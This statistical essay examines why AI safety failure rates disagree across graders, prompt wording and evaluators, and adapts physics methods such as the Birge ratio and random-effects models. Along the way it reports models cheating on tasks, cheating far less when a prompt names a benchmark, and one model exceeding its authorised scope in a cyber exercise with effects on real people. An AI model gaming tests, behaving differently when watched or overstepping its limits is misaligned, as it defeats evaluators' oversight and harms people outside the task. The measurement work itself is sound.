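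Sometimes no average is suitable. When Trassinelli and Maxton combined PDG's measurements of the proton's radius, the curve had two peaks, and a single value with an error bar would have hidden one of them. They recommend using the whole curve in such cases. A compiler who cannot publish a curve can at least publish both values.

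## How far do AI safety measurements from different sources disagree?

Physicists can compare sixteen values of the gravitational constant, G, from separate experiments, but it is rare to find even two published measurements of the same unsafe behaviour in the same AI model. Most of the evidence on disagreement therefore comes from studies in which researchers kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the grader. In one study, this changed the measured failure rate by a factor of four.

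### Grading the same answers twice

Many safety tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the model's failure rate under such an attack. To find out how much this rate depends on the grader, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used two attacks to send 520 harmful requests to two small models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran eight graders on the 2,080 answers. One grader was a program that searches for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text, and four were prompts asking OpenAI's GPT-4o for a verdict.

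One researcher also hand-labelled the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack, which adds a string of characters to each request. The failure rate by those labels was 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes came from the same 520 Llama-3 answers, among which a classifier called HarmBench counted 10 failures and OpenAI's Moderation tool counted 40.

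Sampling error contributes nothing to the gap between those two rates, because both graders saw the same answers. Someone who saw only the rates would not know this, but could calculate 95% intervals for sampling error. With 520 cases each, the intervals run from 1.0% to 3.5% and from 5.7% to 10.3%. They do not overlap, and the hand-labelled rate of 5.0% lies outside both.

The choice of grader can also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-2 looks more vulnerable than Llama-3 under HarmBench (4.4% against 1.9%) but less vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels show little difference between the two. Larger effects keep the same direction when the grader changes. The second attack disables the part of a model's internal activity that produces refusals, and it was far more effective than the first according to all eight graders, though their estimates of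 the difference ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

Wan and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to differences in what counts as harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while HarmBench and one of the GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody. Other disagreements look like mistakes. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the answer but not the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that human labelers did not count as failures. The refusal-phrase program identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

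All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers and judged 918 of those harmless. The 112 contested answers include 39 of the 48 that the researcher labelled as failures. A grader would report a failure rate of 11.7% if it counted every contested answer as a failure, and 1.0% if it counted none. When failures are rare, a fairly small number of borderline answers can determine most of the rate.

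High raw agreement can be misleading. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of answers, but a grader that flagged the same number of answers at random would have agreed on about 90%, because most answers were harmless. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa (κ), which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI Moderation's κ was only 0.21. The best of the eight graders, a GPT-4o prompt with written criteria, reached 0.81.

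Two graders can also report similar rates while flagging different answers. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 answers across both models and human labelers flagged 48, a difference of one percentage point. But the tool caught only 13 of the 48 that the labelers flagged. It missed the other 35 and wrongly flagged 45 more, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the totals.

Even with one grader, the failure rate depends on the cutoff score the evaluator chooses. With one prompt, GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5, as some published work does, gave 1.3%. Another prompt used a scale from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff changed because most scores were close to 0 or 10.

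These rates describe two old, small models, and the reference labels come from one person. A second study, *MUSE* (2026), found a similar problem with newer graders. To choose a grader for a testing platform, it gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same 190 answers and the same instructions. GPT-4o classified 12.1% of the answers as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 classified 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about that category, GPT-4o chose full compliance and GPT-5.2 did not. The difference is therefore systematic, because if each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, all 14 would have gone the same way only about once in 8,000 trials.

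| What changed | Failure rates | Answers | Gap divided by its sampling uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader (HarmBench or OpenAI Moderation) | 1.9% and 7.7% | 520 | 4.4 |
| Cutoff on a five-point scale (5 or 3) | 1.3% and 4.6% | 1,040 | 4.5 |
| Grader (GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o) | 4.7% and 12.1% | 190 | 2.6 |

The last column is calculated as if each pair of rates came from two separate samples, which a reader comparing two published reports would have to assume. All three gaps exceed the usual threshold of two.

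A grader's instructions may matter more than the model it runs on. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes seven graders applied to the same data, with an overall κ of 0.23. Two ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and their κ was 0.03, hardly better than chance. Two others ran on models from different companies and had a κ of 0.67. The comparison is only suggestive, because one of the Haiku graders produced a continuous score and the other a category.

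### How often are automated graders wrong?

When graders disagree, some of them must be wrong by any single standard, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with human labels. The researchers attacked four models with requests from the HarmBench test, used one automated grader to find answers that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People judged only 1,437 of these harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a set of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, four other automated graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

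That result applies to difficult cases. Every answer in the set had already triggered one automated grader, so the set contained few of the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test. Graders do much better when plain refusals are included, as Wan and colleagues' 918 unanimous verdicts show. But a failure rate depends on the difficult cases, so good performance on easy ones is only weak evidence that the rate is accurate.

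False alarms become more serious when an attacker can try many times. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. The evaluator could then record a successful attack even though every answer was harmless.

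The paper recommends multiplying a reported rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people also judge harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported rate of 40% would fall to about 9%. This removes false alarms but does not add back missed failures, which the study could not count because people labelled only flagged answers. In Wan and colleagues' data, the correction would make the HarmBench rate less accurate. The classifier flagged 33 answers, 27 of them correctly, while the human labels put the true number at 48. Correcting for precision alone would lower the estimate from 33 to 27.

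The human labellers in the two studies also followed different rules. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for weapons and hacking, but for fake news they required a plausible risk of harm. The same joke article could therefore count as harmful in the first study but not in the second, even if both labellers applied their rules correctly.

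### Adding one sentence to the prompt

Other parts of the test setup can change the failure rate as much as the grader can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a tempting way to cheat on a task and took it in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced that to 7%.

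The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. Two evaluators could therefore grade every run correctly and still disagree, with one reporting that the new version cheats 23 percentage points less often than the old one and the other reporting 46 points. A fixed correction for the wording of the prompt would not reconcile their results, because the effect of the wording depends on the model.

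This experiment used one task, chosen because models cheat on it. Across a wider set of tasks, the cheating rate averaged about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The choice of tasks changed the Fable 5.2 rate by a factor of about three. In an OpenAI paper, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. They investigate whether public records of real conversations can help outside evaluators predict how models behave in use.

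### Two evaluators, one model

Separate evaluators rarely publish measurements of the same behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but each company used its own tests. The US and UK government institutes for AI safety jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, using tests that NIST describes as "separate but complementary". Dividing the work this way is sensible when time is short, but someone compiling the results would want both institutes to measure the same behaviour.

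System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes include outside results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on the company's own tests of whether the model notices it is being evaluated, followed by sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. Outside evaluators do not test every model. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, a first for an Anthropic model.

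UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated an incident in a 2026 UK AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval for sampling error of about 11% to 35%. Another evaluator could run the same exercise and find a rate of 12% or 33% without contradicting UK AISI's result.

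UK AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day as Anthropic's. It repeated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

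According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Better training should also improve behaviour outside tests, while recognising a test might not. Wider error bars would not help settle this, because the two organizations could agree exactly on the rates and still disagree about how to interpret them.

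### Does Claude Mythos 5.2 know when it is being tested?

Two recent percentages for Claude Mythos 5.2 appear to disagree sharply. In November 2026, Anthropic reported signs that the model recognised a test (evaluation awareness) in 43% of its audit transcripts. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gave a figure of 96% for a pre-release version.

Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 53 percentage points. Even if each percentage came from only 50 transcripts, the gap would be about seven times its standard uncertainty.

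However, Anthropic's 43% and UK AISI's 96% are based on different definitions of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's method from the system card. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a grader then scores it from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence of awareness is weak, or that the awareness is not connected to anything the model does. Only scores of 6 or more, which require a link between the awareness and a concrete choice, count towards the 43%. UK AISI's 96% is the share of cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

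Suppose Mythos 5.2's reasoning raises the possibility that it is in such a test, but this doesn't change its behaviour. UK AISI's definition includes that case, but Anthropic's does not. Anthropic's definition is broader in another respect, because it covers any kind of test. Both percentages could therefore be correct. Anyone applying a statistical rule to such results first has to establish whether they measure the same quantity.

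Comparisons between Anthropic's own figures are easier to interpret. Using the same threshold, the company reported 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. If the later audits were about as large, the 7-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be 4.9 times its standard uncertainty.

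But that calculation treats all 2,300 sessions as independent. If two sessions based on the same scenario always gave the same result, the effective sample would be 1,150, and the difference would be 3.4 standard uncertainties. Either way, sampling error is unlikely to explain the increase. A change in how well the tools detect awareness could still contribute to it.

Cheema argues that even the meaning of the 43% is unclear because the system card is confusingly worded and discloses the results incompletely. The post's stronger complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour. To judge how far to trust a low failure rate, a reader needs to know how much higher it would be if the model did not suspect a test. The experiment by peralice gives a rough answer for one task with Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos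 5.2 but stricter safeguards.

Evaluators can also disagree about what follows from a measurement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts two judgements about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic go about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for this kind of risk, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's estimate should inform Anthropic's decision, but the two can't be averaged because the decision is not a measurement.

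### How evaluators report uncertainty

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, so a rate of 5% may refer to rude answers or to instructions for a weapon. The reviewers recommend calling such a rate an observed frequency, because "probability" suggests it also applies outside the test.

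System cards also lacked error bars in early 2025, according to the blog post *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025). It quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who blamed "bad historical convention and laziness" along with the demands of writing for a worldwide audience. He said that OpenAI did measure error bars internally, and that ambiguity about the sample size can be a real difficulty.

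Sanders gave the example of a test with 150 questions and 10 answers to each. Suppose the failure rate is 5%. If all 1,500 answers are independent, the standard uncertainty is about 0.6 percentage points. If the model either always passes or always fails a given question, the extra answers add no information, and the standard uncertainty is 1.8 points. The right figure usually lies somewhere in between, so an error bar is hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains how repeated answers were treated. Questions on the same topic raise the same problem.

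Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Anthropic published in 2024, was an early proposal for dealing with this. According to the blog post's summary, Miller recommended sampling answers repeatedly, using standard errors that remain valid when results are related, checking whether the wording of questions changes the results, and including enough questions to detect the differences of interest. These steps would improve most published rates, but they would not reveal a grader that consistently counts too many failures.

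Some results in the newest system cards include enough information for readers to calculate an interval. Mowshowitz quotes one from the Mythos 5.2 card, in which 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That is 81%, with a 95% interval for sampling error from about 57% to 93%. The interval does not account for participants misjudging what they could have done alone, which may well be the larger source of error.

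Other weaknesses are hard to express as an interval, and a plain explanation of them is more useful than a wider error bar. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a test of whether a model can run online influence campaigns. A version of the model without the usual refusals scored in the range associated with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to show differences between capable models.

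An evaluator may also know the direction of an error but not its size. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had found by hand. It then described its cheating rates as lower bounds. A symmetric error bar around such a rate would wrongly imply that the true rate could just as easily be lower as higher.

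### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM is the most detailed standard for these reports, and it applies to tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its criteria cover how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, AI companies and civil society. They say in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

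Several items on its checklist address the problems described above:

- The number of test items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.
- For human graders, who they were, how they worked and how well they agreed.
- For automated graders, the underlying model, the grading process and whether anyone compared it with people or other graders.
- The exact version of the model, the safeguards in force and the methods used to draw out its abilities.
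- Results under alternative test conditions.
- Any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results.

If publishing a detail could help someone cause harm, the developer can instead give it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. With this information, a reader could often work out why two failure rates differ. Someone comparing the results for Mythos 5.2, for example, would know which version each evaluator tested and under what conditions.

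The STREAM checklist has gaps, though. It includes a measure of uncertainty but not a list of the errors that measure covers, so an interval for sampling error alone would be enough. As worded, the item on automated graders covers only whether the report states that a comparison took place, and a developer could answer that nobody had made one. The checklist also has no item on having a second evaluator repeat the measurement.

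*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal, fills the first gap. It asks evaluators to report which sources of uncertainty they considered, which they left out and why. Examples include sampling, the grader, variation in the model and prompting. It also asks them to report how sensitive the results are to those choices and what assumptions underlie the error bars.

An appendix to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training models to be safe, states in one sentence that its 95% intervals cover variation across prompts or test items, but not grader mistakes or differences between training runs. For attack success rates, the researchers used the bootstrap, which means they drew random samples of the test prompts thousands of times and recorded how much the rate varied. Every sample uses the same grader's verdicts, so this method cannot detect whether the grader is too strict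 or too lenient.

An interval that covers only sampling error can omit a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of grader. Of the 1,040 answers that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, the refusal-phrase program counted 6.5% as failures, and the three classifiers counted 6.3%, 5.6% and 3.2%. These four rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, while the standard uncertainty from sampling is about 0.7 points. Including the choice among these four graders would therefore more than double the error bar.

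## Can the Birge ratio be applied to AI safety scores?

Birge's rule assumes that all the results it combines are estimates of the same number. This makes it a candidate for combining results from evaluators who test the same model in the same way, but not from developers who each test their own model. If one developer reports a failure rate of 2% and another reports 9%, the second model may be less safe, and wider error bars would hide that from a customer choosing between the two. R can be large here even when every stated uncertainty is correct, because it mostly measures how much the models differ.

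### What has to match

Two tests of a model with the same name may still measure different things. Before calculating R, a compiler has to check at least the following:

- **Model version.** Developers often give outside evaluators a pre-release version and then keep training it.
- **Safeguards.** The model may run with or without its trained refusals, and with or without the filters that block dangerous requests.
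- **Prompts and tools.** These include the test cases, the instructions that precede them and the software through which the model acts.
- **Attempts.** A rate per attempt differs from the share of cases with at least one failure in ten attempts.
- **Grader.** The definition of a failure, the cutoff score and the person or program applying them all affect the rate.

Safeguards are the easiest of these to overlook, because developers often report results for only one condition. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety reports of leading companies. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only tests with safeguards in place. Anthropic tested dangerous abilities in "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not clearly define the term, so "safeguards off" may mean different things in different reports.

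It is worth testing a model both with safeguards off, to estimate what it could do for someone who got around them, and with safeguards on, to estimate how often they fail. In a small demonstration, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Averaging a model's knowledge score with its compliance rate would make no sense, however wide the error bar.

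### One model, two scores

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup can affect a score even when the model and tasks stay the same. It measures ability, not safety, but it has unusually clear documentation of two setups. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup.

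The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes them in an analysis of an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the adapted one to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It reports both scores and labels them.

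If a compiler gave the two GPT-6.2 Astra scores equal uncertainties, Birge's rule would combine them into 85% with an uncertainty of 15 points. Repeating either test would not produce a score of 85%. The wide error bar would also suggest poor measurement, even though both scores may be accurate to within a point or two.

A fixed correction would not work for differences in setup, just as it would not for differences in prompt wording. The adapted setup added 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra but 48 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which went from 49.8% to 97.5%. For GPT-6 Astra, the gain depended on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. Across those settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

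Mixing setups can also put models in the wrong order. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing that 81.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on a different setup would put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead.

Neither setup is clearly better for measurement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends the settings used in the company's own products, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation is convincing. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The product's own settings are the natural choice for predicting how a product will behave, though a shared setup has obvious advantages for comparing companies.

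Safety tests with long tasks could have the same problem. A model that keeps forgetting its plans may be unable to cheat in complicated ways, so a setup like the standard one might produce a low failure rate that would not hold in the finished product.

### When the thing being measured varies

Physicists face a version of this problem when they measure the radioactivity of a few detector parts to predict the radioactivity of all of them. Varriano and Detwiler point out that Birge's rule does not account for real differences between the parts.

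They illustrate this with six hypothetical samples, modelled on real results and measured in picograms of contaminant per gram of material: 5 ± 2, 50 ± 10, 150 ± 50, 200 ± 50, 350 ± 50 and 800 ± 250. The cleanest sample also has the smallest uncertainty, which gives it 96% of the weight. The weighted mean is 8, and R is about 4.5, so Birge's rule gives 8 ± 9, although five of the six samples measure 50 or more. A prediction of a whole detector's radioactivity based on the figure of 8 would probably be far too low.

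Varriano and Detwiler instead add a common variance for differences between parts, as a random-effects model does. Their average is 214 ± 116, and they estimate that individual parts vary around it with a standard deviation of 271. In simulations of 100 parts with three or ten measurements, the Birge interval in many cases contained the true total much less often than it should have. Their own intervals were usually closer to the right coverage, though they were slightly too narrow with only three very precise measurements and too wide when the parts came in uniform batches.

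AI test setups resemble these parts. People use a model with many different instructions, tools and kinds of request, and each test samples only a few of them. If a model cheats in 2% of office tasks and 9% of programming tasks, both rates are correct, and the difference between them reflects how the model behaves. The average rate over all uses may still be worth knowing, but its uncertainty has to account for how much the rate varies between uses.

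Varriano and Detwiler often cannot tell whether samples differ because of how the parts were made or because of how the laboratory handled them. AI evaluators can find the cause of a difference more easily because they can save a model's answers and have someone else grade them again, whereas a radioactivity measurement may use up the sample. If the gap between two failure rates disappears when one grader marks both sets of answers, the graders caused it. If the gap remains, the cause is the model version, the prompts or another part of the setup.

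### Three evaluators and one model

Suppose three organisations test one model for the same unsafe behaviour and believe that their setups match. In this invented example, the developer finds 10 failures in 500 cases, a government tester finds 25 in 500, and an outside evaluator finds 27 in 300. A failure rate p measured on n cases has a standard uncertainty from sampling of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| | Failures | Rate | u (percentage points) | Share of weight | u (log-odds) | Share of weight (log-odds) |
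|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10/500 | 2% | 0.63 | 64% | 0.32 | 17% |
| Government tester | 25/500 | 5% | 0.97 | 27% | 0.21 | 41% |
| Outside evaluator | 27/300 | 9% | 1.65 | 9% | 0.20 | 42% |

On the percentage scale, the weighted mean is 3.4% with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. Chi-squared is 19.2 where 2 is expected, so R is 3.1, and Birge's rule widens the uncertainty to 1.6 points. If all three tests had the same true failure rate, sampling error would produce an R this large only about one time in 15,000, so something else must differ between the tests.

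The weighted average of 3.4% looks suspiciously low. The three organisations together found 62 failures in 1,300 cases, or 4.8%, and two of their three rates are above 3.4%. The developer's result has nearly two thirds of the weight, although the developer ran no more cases than the government tester.

This happens because each tester's uncertainty is calculated from its own measured rate. For rare failures, the variance is roughly p/n, so the weight is roughly n/p. Between two tests of equal size, the one with half the measured failure rate gets about twice the weight. A lenient grader therefore affects the average in two ways, by lowering the developer's measured rate and by making that rate look more precise.

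The effect appears even when nothing is wrong with any test. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, and two evaluators with 500 cases each happen to find 20 and 30 failures. Their pooled failure rate is exactly 5%, but the weighted mean is 4.8% because the evaluator that found fewer failures gets more weight. Multiplying both uncertainties by R can't correct this because it leaves their relative weights unchanged.

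Symmetric error bars also work poorly for small percentages. With only three results, a 95% interval requires a multiplier of 4.3 from Student's t distribution, instead of about 2. On the percentage scale, the resulting interval runs from −3% to 10%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

### Using log-odds instead

Statisticians often avoid these problems by working with log-odds. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of passes, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For the developer, the odds are 10/490, or 0.020, and the log-odds are −3.89. Log-odds have no lower limit, and every value converts back to a percentage above zero, so the converted interval never falls below zero. When failure rates are small, doubling the rate raises the log-odds by about the same amount, whether the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 4% to 8%.

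The standard uncertainty of the log-odds is

√(1/failures + 1/passes).

The log-odds of the developer's failure rate has a standard uncertainty of √(1/10 + 1/490) = 0.32. The weighted mean of the three log-odds is −2.84, which corresponds to a failure rate of 5.5%. The Birge ratio R is 3.0, close to its value on the percentage scale. After the standard uncertainty of the mean is multiplied by R, the interval of one standard uncertainty runs from 3.8% to 8.0%.

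Changing the scale has therefore raised the average from 3.4% to 5.5% without any change in the data. When failures are rare, the variance of the log-odds is roughly 1 divided by the number of failures, so the weight is roughly the number of failures. The developer had 10 failures and the government tester had 25, so the developer now has 0.4 times the government tester's weight, down from 2.4 times on the percentage scale.

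Averaging on the log-odds scale can also bias the result, but in the opposite direction from averaging percentages. In the example of 20 and 30 failures in 500 cases each, the log-odds average is 5.1%, while the combined count gives 5.0%. This error is smaller than the one on the percentage scale, but both arise because chance variation in a result affects the weight it receives.

A compiler who believes there is one true rate should calculate all three uncertainties from the best estimate of it, the combined 4.8%. The weights then depend only on the number of cases. The combined rate has an uncertainty of 0.6 points, R is 3.2, and the widened uncertainty is 1.9 points. This version of Birge's calculation is the simplest and the most consistent with its assumption of one true rate.

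R hardly depends on the choice of scale and is between 3.0 and 3.2 in all three versions. It therefore works well here, as in physics, as a warning that sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement. The average and its error bar depend more on the scale, so they would be hard to interpret in a report that didn't name it.

A warning of this kind is most useful if someone then looks for the cause, because the three organisations can learn more from that than from an average with a widened uncertainty. Suppose the government tester's grader marks the outside evaluator's 300 answers again and counts 16 failures instead of 27. The outside evaluator's rate falls to 5.3%, close to the government tester's 5%. The developer's 2% is still 2.6 standard uncertainties below the government tester's rate, so that gap needs a separate explanation, perhaps a different model version or easier prompts.

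### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often produce no failures, and Birge's formula doesn't work in that case. If the developer had found 0 failures in 500 cases, the estimated uncertainty of its result would be √(0 × 1/500) = 0. That result would have infinite weight, so the weighted average of all three results would be 0% with no uncertainty, whatever the other two were.

The failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6% after 500 cases without a failure, but only that it is below about 6% after 50.

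On the log-odds scale, zero failures cause the opposite problem. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the variance includes 1 divided by the number of failures, so it becomes infinite and the result gets no weight. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a pass to every result. The developer's 500 cases with no failures then receive only 1% of the weight, and the average of the three results is 6.6%. With the developer's original 10 failures, the same correction gives 5.6%, so the method wrongly raises the estimated failure rate when the developer finds fewer failures.

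Varriano and Detwiler offer another remedy, which is to treat an upper limit as a measurement of zero. Its standard uncertainty is the limit divided by the matching number of standard deviations, 1.96 for a 95% limit, so the developer's limit of 0.6% becomes 0 ± 0.3%. In a weighted average with the other two rates, this value gets 88% of the weight and the average is 0.7%, although the three organisations together found 52 failures in 1,300 cases, or 4%.

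The method better suits the measurements it was designed for. Varriano and Detwiler choose it because most of their laboratories subtract a substantial background, which makes the errors roughly normal. They note that very small counts without a background follow a different distribution. A safety test with no failures usually gives a count of this kind.

PDG normally quotes the strongest upper limit instead of averaging or combining limits. It makes rare exceptions for limits that it can re-express as measurements with normally distributed errors. This works for particle physics because two experiments looking for the same decay can set different limits without contradicting each other, and the stronger limit is more informative.

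AI developers should follow that practice in keeping upper limits out of a weighted mean, but not in quoting the strongest limit, which would reward whoever ran the easiest test. The developer's limit of 0.6% does not supersede the government tester's 5%. If both had used the same setup and the true failure rate were 4%, the chance of no failures in 500 cases would be less than one in 500 million, so the two organisations must have tested different things.

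When several clean tests share a setup, adding up their cases is better than choosing one limit. Two evaluators with 500 and 1,000 clean cases could report limits of 0.6% and 0.3%, but their combined 1,500 cases give a limit of 0.2%. This calculation requires only the counts, without error bars, which is a good reason to publish the counts.

### Allowing the setups to differ

Birge's rule assumes that the error each tester leaves out is proportional to its stated uncertainty. This is sometimes plausible for physical measurements, but the stated uncertainty of a failure rate usually reflects only the number of cases. Running four times as many cases halves the sampling error but does not reduce the error from a grader that is too lenient.

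The developer can make the average match its own result just by running more cases. Suppose it extends its test from 500 to 50,000 cases and still finds a rate of 2%, while the other two organisations change nothing. Birge's rule on the percentage scale now gives 2.0% with a widened uncertainty of 0.2 points. R has risen from 3.1 to 3.7, so the disagreement is, if anything, stronger than before, but the final uncertainty has shrunk to about a seventh of its earlier value.

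A random-effects model allows for differences between setups by adding the same amount, τ², to the variance of every result. The table compares this model with the other methods on the original data.

| Method | Average failure rate | Interval of one standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Birge's rule, percentages | 3.4% | 1.9% to 5.0% |
| Birge's rule, one shared rate | 4.8% | 2.9% to 6.7% |
| Birge's rule, log-odds | 5.5% | 3.8% to 8.0% |
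| Random effects, percentages | 5.1% | 3.3% to 6.9% |
| Random effects, log-odds | 4.7% | 3.2% to 6.9% |

The random-effects averages on the two scales differ by 0.4 points, compared with 2.1 points under Birge's rule. On the percentage scale, τ is 2.9 points, larger than any of the three sampling uncertainties, so it largely determines the weights, and the developer's share of the weight falls from 64% to 37%. If the developer extended its test to 50,000 cases, its share would stay at about 37% and the result at 5.0 ± 1.8%.

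Testing more cases would hardly reduce this uncertainty. Even if all three testers eliminated sampling error, the uncertainty would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7 points, because three setups are too few to show how the model behaves across setups in general. Varriano and Detwiler's formula has the same feature, and they recommend measuring several parts wherever possible.

On the log-odds scale, τ is 0.66, so the odds of failure in one setup typically differ from the average by a factor of about two. Under this model, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that a fourth tester's own setup would have a true failure rate between 2% and 10%.

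With three results, the random-effects model can estimate τ only roughly, so the range from 2% to 10% is itself uncertain. The model gives the results nearly equal weights, so a careless test counts almost as much as a careful one. It also treats the three setups as a random sample of the setups that matter, but nobody chose them that way. Testers may all prefer short tasks in English, for instance, which would make the estimate a poor guide to long tasks in other languages. When some tests find no failures, fitting the model directly to the counts is better because it avoids the half-failure correction.

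### Conditions for using the rule

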